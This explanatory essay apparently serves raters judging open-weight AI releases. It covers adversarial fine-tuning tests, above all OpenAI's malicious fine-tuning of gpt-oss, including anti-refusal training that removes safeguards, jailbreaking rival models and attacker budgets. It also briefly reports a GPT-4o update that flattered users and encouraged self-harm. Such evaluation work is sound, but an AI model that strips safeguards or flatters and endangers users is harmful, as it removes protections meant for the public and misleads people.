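# Adversarial fine-tuning tests as a criterion for rating open-weight AI releases

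## What is an adversarial fine-tuning evaluation, and why would a rater ask for one?

An adversarial fine-tuning evaluation is a test in which an evaluator trains an AI model further, as an attacker might, and then measures how much the altered model can do in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. Evaluators run this test because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its behaviour can change after release. Organisations that rate AI developers on safety therefore have a reason to ask whether a developer ran this test on its own model before publishing it, and how hard it tried to make the model dangerous.

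### Open weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them mainly through pretraining, a long and expensive run over trillions of fragments of text, in which models pick up most of their core knowledge. Companies differ in how much access they give to the resulting model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes a range from models that outsiders cannot access, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download. The weights of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 can be downloaded. Most such releases leave out the training code and data, so specialists prefer the term "open-weight" to the more familiar "open source".

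Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on chosen data or rewards. Most of it is harmless. People fine-tune open models to handle minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model.

Developers also fine-tune their own models to make them safer. In refusal training, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining, until it reliably refuses such requests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the industry's main technique against misuse and one of the few protections that remain when the weights are released. Content filters, usage monitoring and account bans all run outside the model, so someone running a private copy can leave them out.

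### What a refusal rate leaves out

The usual safety measure for an open release has been the refusal rate, the share of a set of harmful prompts that the model declines. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this rate describes only the released version, while a determined attacker would use a modified one.

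In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, writes that dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuned safeguards. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at fewer than 100 examples, even for techniques that researchers designed to make open models harder to misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

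*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation from Jain and colleagues (2023) that may explain why refusal training can be undone with so little further training. They argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training on a relevant task brings the covered ability back. If refusal training works like that, the dangerous knowledge from pretraining is still in the model.

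Refusals can also hide an ability from the evaluator. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open-weight model family it released in August 2025, the released version scored 0.0 on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. A rater who treated that score as a measure of knowledge would badly underestimate the model. The error probably grows with model size. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards widens with scale.

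### Training for compliance and training for skill

An attacker may fine-tune a model to make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse or to make it better at a task, and these goals require very different amounts of resources.

Anti-refusal training teaches a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and the result is called a helpful-only model. Suppose a company had trained a recipe assistant to refuse every question about wine. Its pretraining data would have included plenty of writing about wine, so a short round of training on answered wine questions would get it to answer them. Its answers would be about as good as its existing knowledge allowed.

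Domain capability training improves a model's skill in a particular area. For example, a model may write poorly in a minority language because it has seen too little of it, not because it has been trained to refuse. Improving it requires collecting good text, perhaps paying speakers to correct its attempts, and training for long enough to see a difference. Data and expertise are as likely to run short as computing power. In a dangerous field, the same work might involve specialist datasets and practice with tools such as a web browser. Wallace and colleagues add that the gain could be a by-product, since training a model to be good at general science or defensive security also improves skills that an attacker can use.

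A test that covers only one of these jobs is easy to misread. An evaluator who only strips refusals measures what the model could already do, which may fall well short of what a funded group could train it to do. If the evaluator trains for skill but leaves the refusals in place, the model may score zero on tasks it can do because it refuses them.

### Capability ceiling and safeguard durability

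People often confuse two kinds of test that both begin with an attack on the model. A capability-ceiling test measures how good the model is at dangerous tasks after the attack. A safeguard-durability test measures how much tampering the model's built-in protections survive. Tampering means any change to the weights or internal states, including fine-tuning, and researchers usually measure the amount in training steps or examples.

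Qi and colleagues compare durability claims to the ratings on household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not depend on what is inside the safe, whereas a ceiling test, to extend their comparison, would list the contents.

A model can lose its safeguards under fine-tuning and still fall short of a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's anti-refusal training cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, so its safeguards were not durable. Yet its most capable fine-tuned versions still scored, in aggregate, below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its own danger level.

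O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had filtered material on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). The models performed poorly on questions used as a proxy for biological-threat knowledge, even after as many as 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. That was more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defences in the study withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together. A good result against fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't show how well a model would resist an attacker who also uses retrieval. Step counts can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because thousands of steps may take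 only minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out.

Durability figures can also change with small differences in how a test is run. Qi and colleagues repeated the published evaluation of a defence called RepNoise with the original model, code, data and settings, but let the order of the training examples vary at random across five runs. They found that this change alone could make the defence fail. Small changes to the training software or to the wording of the test prompts also shifted results for the defences they examined. *TamperBench* (2026), a public toolkit that runs nine tampering attacks against 21 open-weight models, is meant to standardise such comparisons.

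For a rater worried about mass-casualty misuse, the ceiling is more useful than durability. If a model remains weak after a serious attack, losing its refusals adds little to that danger. If it becomes strong, the only protection left is durable safeguards, and Casper and colleagues doubt that practical methods can do more than make harmful fine-tuning laborious. Durability still matters for harms that need no rare expertise. Casper and colleagues also note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, which tests of biology or hacking skill would not detect.

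### Thresholds and proxies

A model's capability ceiling means little until someone compares it with a threshold. Most large developers have policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the policy calls for stronger measures. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

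If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can respond to a crossed threshold with closer monitoring or by limiting access to verified users. Publishing the weights rules out most such responses, so the threshold comes close to deciding whether to release the model at all. In the version of Meta's framework that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates, "High" means do not release.

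Tse and colleagues go further and argue that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of as-released capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody oversees its use. Measuring the model after an attack already accounts for modification in the score, but no test of the model can capture the lack of oversight.

Evaluators estimate dangerous skills with harmless tests called proxy evaluations, because they can't responsibly measure biological-weapons skill by having novices build weapons. They may ask a model to find mistakes in a laboratory protocol, or to solve the puzzles that security students use in hacking competitions. One widely used proxy is WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice quiz with four options per question. Biology specialists wrote its questions to test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without including the dangerous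 knowledge itself.

Proxies can mislead in either direction. Qi and colleagues observed that a model's accuracy on the WMDP quizzes was sometimes unrelated to whether it had lost the knowledge being tested. Wallace and colleagues hold that a good score on cybersecurity proxies does not establish "High" capability, while a poor one strongly suggests that the model lacks skills a real attack would need. Zhang quotes a harsher view from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". I think these views are closer than they look, because a poor score can strongly suggest that a model lacks certain skills without showing that it is safe.

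A poor score is good evidence that a model lacks a skill only if the evaluators worked as hard as an attacker would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that researchers still have no rigorous way to estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

### Why open release changes what a developer must test

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts itself. Outsiders soon found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million monthly downloads from the Hugging Face platform when they wrote. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it can't retrieve the copies, see what people do with them, or close an abuser's account.

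Not every attacker needs the skill to carry out an attack, either. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They stress that the tiers interact, since one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. A test that models only the typical user misses this route. Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release, and the UK AI Security Institute calls it "crucial".

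*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) fairly objects that any model customers can fine-tune has this weakness. Researchers have removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. Raters therefore have reason to apply the criterion to closed models with such services too. The two cases still differ, because a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, though imperfectly, and can withdraw the service when something goes wrong.

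### What a scorecard does with such a test

A safety scorecard is a published rating, compiled by outsiders, of how well AI developers manage the risks of their models. Its rubric is the set of written rules that turns evidence about a developer into a score. Each criterion in the rubric names a practice and states what evidence earns full, partial or no credit. Without that precision, a developer could get the same points for a sentence claiming "extensive adversarial testing" as for a documented attack on its own model.

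Outside ratings carry some weight because there are few other checks on developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that external checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models omitted tampering tests, and knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also warn that the lack of common tests rewards developers for superficial safeguards. A scorecard based only on refusal rates would add to that reward.

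It is not enough for a rater to ask whether a developer ran the test, because a weak attack can easily produce a reassuring result. Four kinds of evidence help a rater tell a serious test from a weak one. The attacker budget is the compute, money, data and expertise that the test assumes. Zhang wants developers to fix these assumptions before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. Elicitation is the use of training, tools, prompts and repeated attempts to draw out the most a model can do, and a rater needs some sign that the testers did not stop early. Outside review of the method matters because the developer designs the test and gains from a low score. Disclosure lets people other than the developer and its reviewers judge the result, but a full recipe would help attackers, which is mostly not a problem for other safety reporting. OpenAI published an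 outline of its approach and did not release the modified weights.

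## What did OpenAI do to gpt-oss before release, and what did it find?

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and published its study of how dangerous the model could become on the same day. Wallace and colleagues used a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which they trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity. They then compared it with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3 and rival open-weight models. The paper later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, but the results below are from August 2025.

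### The assumed attacker and the model

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing time. The attacker also has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good outcomes on tasks. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. It is debatable whether the budget is large enough for a worst case, but the tools were certainly powerful. OpenAI's own researchers ran the attack with the training system the company uses for its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They kept gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout.

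OpenAI ran its adversarial fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters, and not on the smaller, less capable gpt-oss-20b. It started from a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before training finished, and judged this copy to be about as capable as the released version. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with the release, gives results for the released version, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those from these tests.

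Before the attack, OpenAI had filtered harmful text out of the checkpoint's pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and had cut several biology datasets to about half their size. It had then trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. The attack removed the refusals but did not restore the missing text.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

For the anti-refusal training, Wallace and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. This stage nearly eliminated refusals and required only slight changes to the settings. The model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They reported this version separately throughout, so readers can tell how much of any gain comes from compliance and how much from new skill.

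For the biology training, OpenAI used a web browser and specialist data. gpt-oss could already browse, but OpenAI trained it to alternate between reasoning and searching because the company's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. The data came from public question sets (including the WMDP quizzes), OpenAI's internal biology and chemistry collections, and the browsing exercises behind its Deep Research product.

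In early experiments, gpt-oss had been furthest behind experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. So OpenAI also built a dataset for this skill by having o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Wallace and colleagues point out that a novice probably could not assemble some of this data, which brings the test closer to an upper bound on what a novice could achieve.

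### Results in biology

Four internal benchmarks covered biology. Each has a baseline from human experts, though the baselines do not all measure the same thing.

| Benchmark | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (open-ended) | Work out from a failed result what is wrong with a published protocol | 54% | Below experts and below o3 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts, below o3 |
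| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% | Below the baseline, one point above o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols that specialists have used themselves | 36.4% | Below experts and below o3 |

OpenAI tested 19 scientists on ProtocolQA, all with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI calls it the "consensus" baseline in the model card and adds a median of 42%. Every model scored below both figures, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on data aimed at this skill.

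The choice of baseline matters more for Tacit Knowledge. The 80% figure is a panel's score, based on the answer most of the experts chose. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and all the models OpenAI tested beat that. So on this benchmark the model scores above one good scientist but below a group of them. Someone planning an attack alone would have no panel to consult, so the lower figure seems at least as relevant.

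For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists wrote out protocols they had used in the laboratory that were not available online. For each protocol, they wrote questions in which someone carries out a step wrongly and gets a bad result. After review, 52 protocols remained. Twelve other specialists with PhDs answered one question on each protocol, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. The benchmark is valuable because the model cannot have memorised the answers, but twelve people is a small sample for estimating a percentile.

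The released model scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused the questions. The fine-tuned model answered them and scored above the expert baseline. Of the four benchmarks, Gryphon is the closest to openly malicious questions. The other three are mostly harmless proxies that the released model rarely refused.

The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than o3 on one benchmark and lower on three. Among open models, it scored about the same as Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on Tacit Knowledge, and slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, the differences between it and R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking were within noise. On TroubleshootingBench, both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss scored higher than the other open models by a statistically significant margin.

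SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran further tests on pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included manual probing, the fine-tuned model "remained below" o3 in overall reliability and depth. The claim that gpt-oss fell short of o3 in biology therefore rests on the internal benchmarks and SecureBio's overall judgement, because the external benchmarks show little or no gap on average.

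Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browser, which suggests an attacker could get much of the gain without collecting specialist data. They also tried a simple way of using more computing power at test time, running several copies of the model on a multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer. This did not raise the score on Tacit Knowledge.

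### Results in cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to automate and scale up their work, so they tested whether the model could hack on its own. They trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program, or solves a similar security puzzle, to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. These challenges were at high-school or university level, or had no level. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

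The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools, and it could browse the web. Solutions to many public challenges are online, so the researchers blocked the sites that hosted them and any page that contained the flag. They observed no cheating.

The training appeared to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the original model's score. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on these challenges. The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where a model must chain several steps together to complete an operation. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, whereas OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved a scenario even then.

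The training did so little partly because the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. In most failures, the model wasted time on long-running commands, made mistakes in calling its tools, or dropped a promising approach too early, which are not really security problems. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tool use, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred security puzzles failed to fix these habits.

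OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best one. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

Patience was another possible route. An attacker can simply run the model again until it succeeds, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts it would take to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted this curve to the scores they had:

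share solved after *k* attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and *α* reflects how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If *α* is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each further attempt adds less. In a hypothetical example, a model with a 5% chance per attempt would need about 27 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success if *α* were 1, but about 730 if *α* were 0.5.

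For gpt-oss, the fit gave 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make that many attempts offline, for instance when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably give the attacker away. They call the estimate naive. OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge for the model card, and if the curve relied on a similar number, 367 is far beyond anything the researchers observed. The figure gives a rough idea of scale, but a rater shouldn't treat it as a measurement of how many attempts an attack takes.

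### From the scores to a release

OpenAI gave two reasons for release. The fine-tuned models fell short of o3, which was itself below High in both domains, and people could already download open models with similar biology skills, so publishing another would add little. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain even after the fine-tuning.

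Wallace and colleagues say that their paper does not determine the level of risk, which OpenAI decides through a wider process that also considers threat models and safeguards. On the day of release, they wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the 2026 conference version, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The later wording is narrower because it concerns only the harm gpt-oss adds beyond existing open models.

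They also say they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can't undo publication, and they wanted to know what it would change. But the same fact could justify focusing on the model's absolute level of danger and leaving a wider safety margin there.

### How far "below o3" can carry the argument

The inference from o3 that gpt-oss is below High is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Wallace and colleagues describe o3 as still well below High in cybersecurity, and gpt-oss could not complete any emulated operation unaided, so an error of a few points would not change the conclusion.

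The margin below OpenAI's High threshold was much smaller in biology. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the method for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the threshold and reports that it had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. Scoring a few points below a model that close to the threshold is weak reassurance, particularly when some of the confidence intervals are several points wide and OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. The case that gpt-oss falls short of High therefore depends heavily on protocol debugging, where both o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the experts. That seems a sensible skill to rely on, since a novice would have to notice what had gone wrong in the laboratory, but none of these benchmarks observed a novice working in one.

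ProtocolQA may also understate what gpt-oss could learn. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill. For cybersecurity, for example, they had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). They used a basic setup in which one model operated a browser or a terminal, although other researchers have had better results when a lead model tracks the work and delegates parts of it. OpenAI states in the model card that its cyber scores are probably lower bounds for reasons like these.

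### Missing knowledge and missing tests

A more specific gap is that OpenAI did not test further pretraining on the documents it had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend on knowing and combining facts, and that this might have produced larger gains than reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI was unusually well placed to check, since it had run the filter itself.

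Wallace and colleagues partly answer this by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology because OpenAI had not cut its biology data in the same way. But after both models had anti-refusal training, they performed about the same. Wallace and colleagues take this to mean that cutting the data had not made gpt-oss much safer, and perhaps also that an attacker would gain little from putting the data back.

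The second conclusion is less well supported. The comparison covers datasets that OpenAI had roughly halved, and a model may learn nearly as much from half of a large collection as from all of it. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the hazardous documents that the filter removed altogether. Those documents may matter, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues stayed weak on hazardous topics even after adversarial fine-tuning. The model probably recovered some of that knowledge through the browser, but only what was on the open web and what it knew to look for.

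OpenAI also tracks a third danger in its Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement. A model rates High if it would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Wallace and colleagues did no capability training for self-improvement. They argued that gpt-oss was far from High, and that its main training had already included so many software and research tasks that a little more would add few gains. OpenAI did run ordinary self-improvement benchmarks. On one that tests whether models can reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own engineers, the gpt-oss models came within two points of o4-mini. Skipping the capability training was probably reasonable in 2025, but the evidence for that decision is an argument and ordinary benchmark scores, so a rater should not count self-improvement as a domain where the developer attacked its own model.

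Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores also leave out things that affect how useful a model is to an attacker, such as how easily someone can fine-tune or run it and how often it makes things up. gpt-oss-120b made things up more often than o4-mini on both of OpenAI's tests of factual recall without browsing. This could mislead a novice who can't tell a wrong instruction from a right one, which would make the model less dangerous than its scores suggest. But gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that ease of use could make it more dangerous than its scores suggest.

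### Unequal treatment of the rival models

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm. They tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking without this training, and on the internal biology benchmarks only gpt-oss had a browser. When one of the other models refused to answer, they used jailbreak prompts to get around the refusal. To estimate roughly what browsing might add, they also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial search product that appears to run on a version of DeepSeek R1.

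The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, since its rivals would presumably have scored higher with the same treatment. Wallace and colleagues similarly expect most differences in setup to favour their own model, so they are more confident in the results where a rival beats it. Their reasoning seems right for the narrow question of whether gpt-oss added much to what was already available.

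Unequal treatment weakens conclusions about absolute danger even more. If a fine-tuned Kimi K2 had scored well above o3, gpt-oss's closeness to existing open models would have been alarming. This study can't show whether that would have happened, because it establishes a ceiling only for gpt-oss. A developer that wants to rely on the existing level of open-weight capability would have to attack at least one rival model as hard as its own.

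The models available for comparison also changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first the main rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's assessment, so OpenAI ran its own follow-up tests and found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If those two models had come out a little later, OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that its release added almost nothing.

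### Many small increments

Because of that dependence on timing, Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A series of open releases could raise the frontier to High or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump.

Suppose each developer releases a model that scores three points above the best open model on some biology benchmark. Three points is within the noise of many tests, so each developer can honestly report no significant advance. After ten such releases, the best open model's score has risen by thirty points. Because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, a test that only measures improvement over existing open models may never block a release.

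gpt-oss may itself have been one of these steps. It was significantly better than its open rivals on TroubleshootingBench, and Wallace and colleagues accept that it may contribute a small amount of new biological capability. They still thought the marginal risk was small, and on their evidence that is fair. But a rater who accepts the same argument from every developer would be measuring each release against a line that keeps moving. An absolute ceiling is the obvious remedy, which brings the argument back to o3 and how close it was to High.

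Wallace and colleagues write that if capabilities keep improving at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High, and developers will need new ways to keep releases safe. They mention methods that stop people from tuning a model towards certain tasks, though the earlier durability results suggest these are far from dependable. They also mention investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

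### What has changed since August 2025

o3 was already becoming outdated as a point of comparison when gpt-oss came out. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with software tools, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to test gpt-oss's biology skills with particular care. They also wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. That stopped being true of OpenAI's models in February 2026, when the company treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution.

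A developer can no longer reassure people about its open model by showing that it is weaker than the best closed ones. That argument worked for cybersecurity in August 2025 because even OpenAI's strongest models were below its High threshold. A model released now could be much weaker than the leading closed models and still be above that threshold. The developer would have to compare it with the threshold itself, or with a specific older model whose level is known, such as o3.

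The result for gpt-oss may also become outdated, even though its weights haven't changed, because the attack used the training methods and helper models of 2025. o3 wrote the flawed protocols for the biology training, and someone repeating the exercise today could use a stronger model. In cybersecurity, much of gpt-oss's difficulty came from general weaknesses in using tools and managing time, which later training methods might reduce. Wallace and colleagues estimated what a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss in August 2025, and finding out what one could do now would require running the attack again with current methods.

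## How large an attacker budget should the test assume?

OpenAI's result for gpt-oss applies only to attackers no stronger than the one OpenAI assumed. Someone with more money, better data or better tools might get further, so a rater needs to know what budget the developer assumed and whether real attackers could exceed it.

### What a budget contains and how to measure it

An attacker's budget includes money, compute, data, expertise and infrastructure. Compute is time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. Infrastructure is the software and hardware that keep a large training run going. Money can pay for compute, data and people who know how to train models, though some data is not for sale.

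Wallace and colleagues quantify only the attacker's compute ("7 figures USD in GPU hours"). Their attacker also had OpenAI's training system and internal datasets, which an outsider could not rent. This makes the test stricter, but it is hard to tell by how much. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining training data is much of an obstacle for attackers.

Researchers also measure the size of an attack in different units. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort, with no agreed standard. A token is a fragment of text, and a step is one update to the model's weights after processing a batch of examples. Compute can be measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

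Training steps are easy to count but are a poor guide to cost. Thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars when the model learns from prepared answers. A reinforcement-learning step can cost far more because the model has to write out many attempts at a problem before each update. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning run of 40 steps that took 763 GPU-hours, or about 19 GPU-hours a step. That is far more compute than the thousands of cheaper steps used, so a rater who compared step counts would rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

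Counting examples causes similar confusion. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers who build defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside teams have found that the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. These figures may be closer than they look, because 10,000 examples take only about 310 steps at 32 examples per step.

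Dollars are the easiest unit to compare with what a real group could afford, but prices change. GPU-hours are easier to compare across tests, as long as the developer names the chip, because newer GPUs do more work in an hour. A developer can report both with little extra effort.

### Four kinds of attacker

Tse and colleagues define four tiers of attacker by their resources. The last column below adds a test that would roughly represent each tier.

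| Tier | Resources | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Published jailbreaks and other off-the-shelf tools; they do not modify the weights | The released model, with jailbreaks |
| Skilled developers | One server, plus public tools for fine-tuning and model editing | Anti-refusal training on a small budget |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can fully fine-tune a model and build agents around it | Anti-refusal training, some domain capability training, and tools |
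| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, proprietary data, and money and compute comparable to a developer's | Long domain capability training with specialist data |

Tse and colleagues attach no costs to these tiers, but a rough estimate for skilled developers is about $16,000 to $20,000, the cost of renting an eight-GPU server for 30 days (5,760 GPU-hours) at October 2026 prices. A hobbyist with savings could afford that. OpenAI's imagined attacker falls between the top two tiers, since it has the tools and data of a well-resourced actor but is assumed to have too little compute to train a comparable model.

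Once a stronger actor has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, anyone else can download it. A developer mainly worried about novices therefore still has to test with the budget of the strongest actor likely to share a modified model.

It is less clear how strong that actor would be. A state weapons programme would have little reason to publish its model. Hobbyists and companies do publish modified models, but much of that work only removes refusals, which is cheap. The sharing argument therefore better supports assuming a professional team's budget than the largest one. Well-resourced actors still matter as direct attackers, and Tse and colleagues ask developers to measure what such an actor could extract from the weights. They also note that risk from the largest models is concentrated among these actors, because running such a model takes substantial compute. This barrier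 is much lower for gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single GPU.

### What seven figures buys

Seven figures could mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two prices for renting an H100, the Nvidia GPU that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, and the median advertised rate that week was $3.53, based on 36 listings. The article does not name the indexes and warns that they are not directly comparable, so the prices give only a rough range. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours.

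| Budget | H100-hours at $2.74 | H100-hours at $3.53 | Share of gpt-oss-120b's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 365,000 | 283,000 | 13–17% |
| $9 million | 3.28 million | 2.55 million | 121–156% |

At these prices, the whole training run would cost between $5.8 million and $7.4 million, which an attacker near the top of the budget range could pay. Wallace and colleagues assume that their attacker lacks the expertise and compute to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but at 2026 prices the compute assumption is safe only for the lower part of the budget range.

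The comparison does understate the cost of building such a model. OpenAI gives the 2.1 million figure in its section on pretraining, so the figure may leave out the later reinforcement learning, and it probably excludes experiments and failed runs. An outsider would also need data and skilled staff. Expertise may be the real barrier, but a developer that relies on that barrier should explain why money could not overcome it.

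Attackers who could build an equivalent model have less to gain from the release, which is a sensible reason to leave them out of the test. But a group with $9 million would still benefit, because it could start from gpt-oss and spend the whole budget on dangerous skills instead of spending most of it on catching up. The exclusion is therefore easier to defend for a group that already has such a model than for one that has only the money to train one.

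Wallace and colleagues do not report how much compute they used, either in the main text or in the appendices of their August 2025 paper. They plot the rise in a biology score against training steps, not compute. The seven-figure budget describes the imagined attacker, and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI spent $9 million, $1 million or much less on its own attack. A test on which a developer spent $50,000 would be weak evidence about what an attacker could do with $5 million.

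### A fixed sum or a share of training compute

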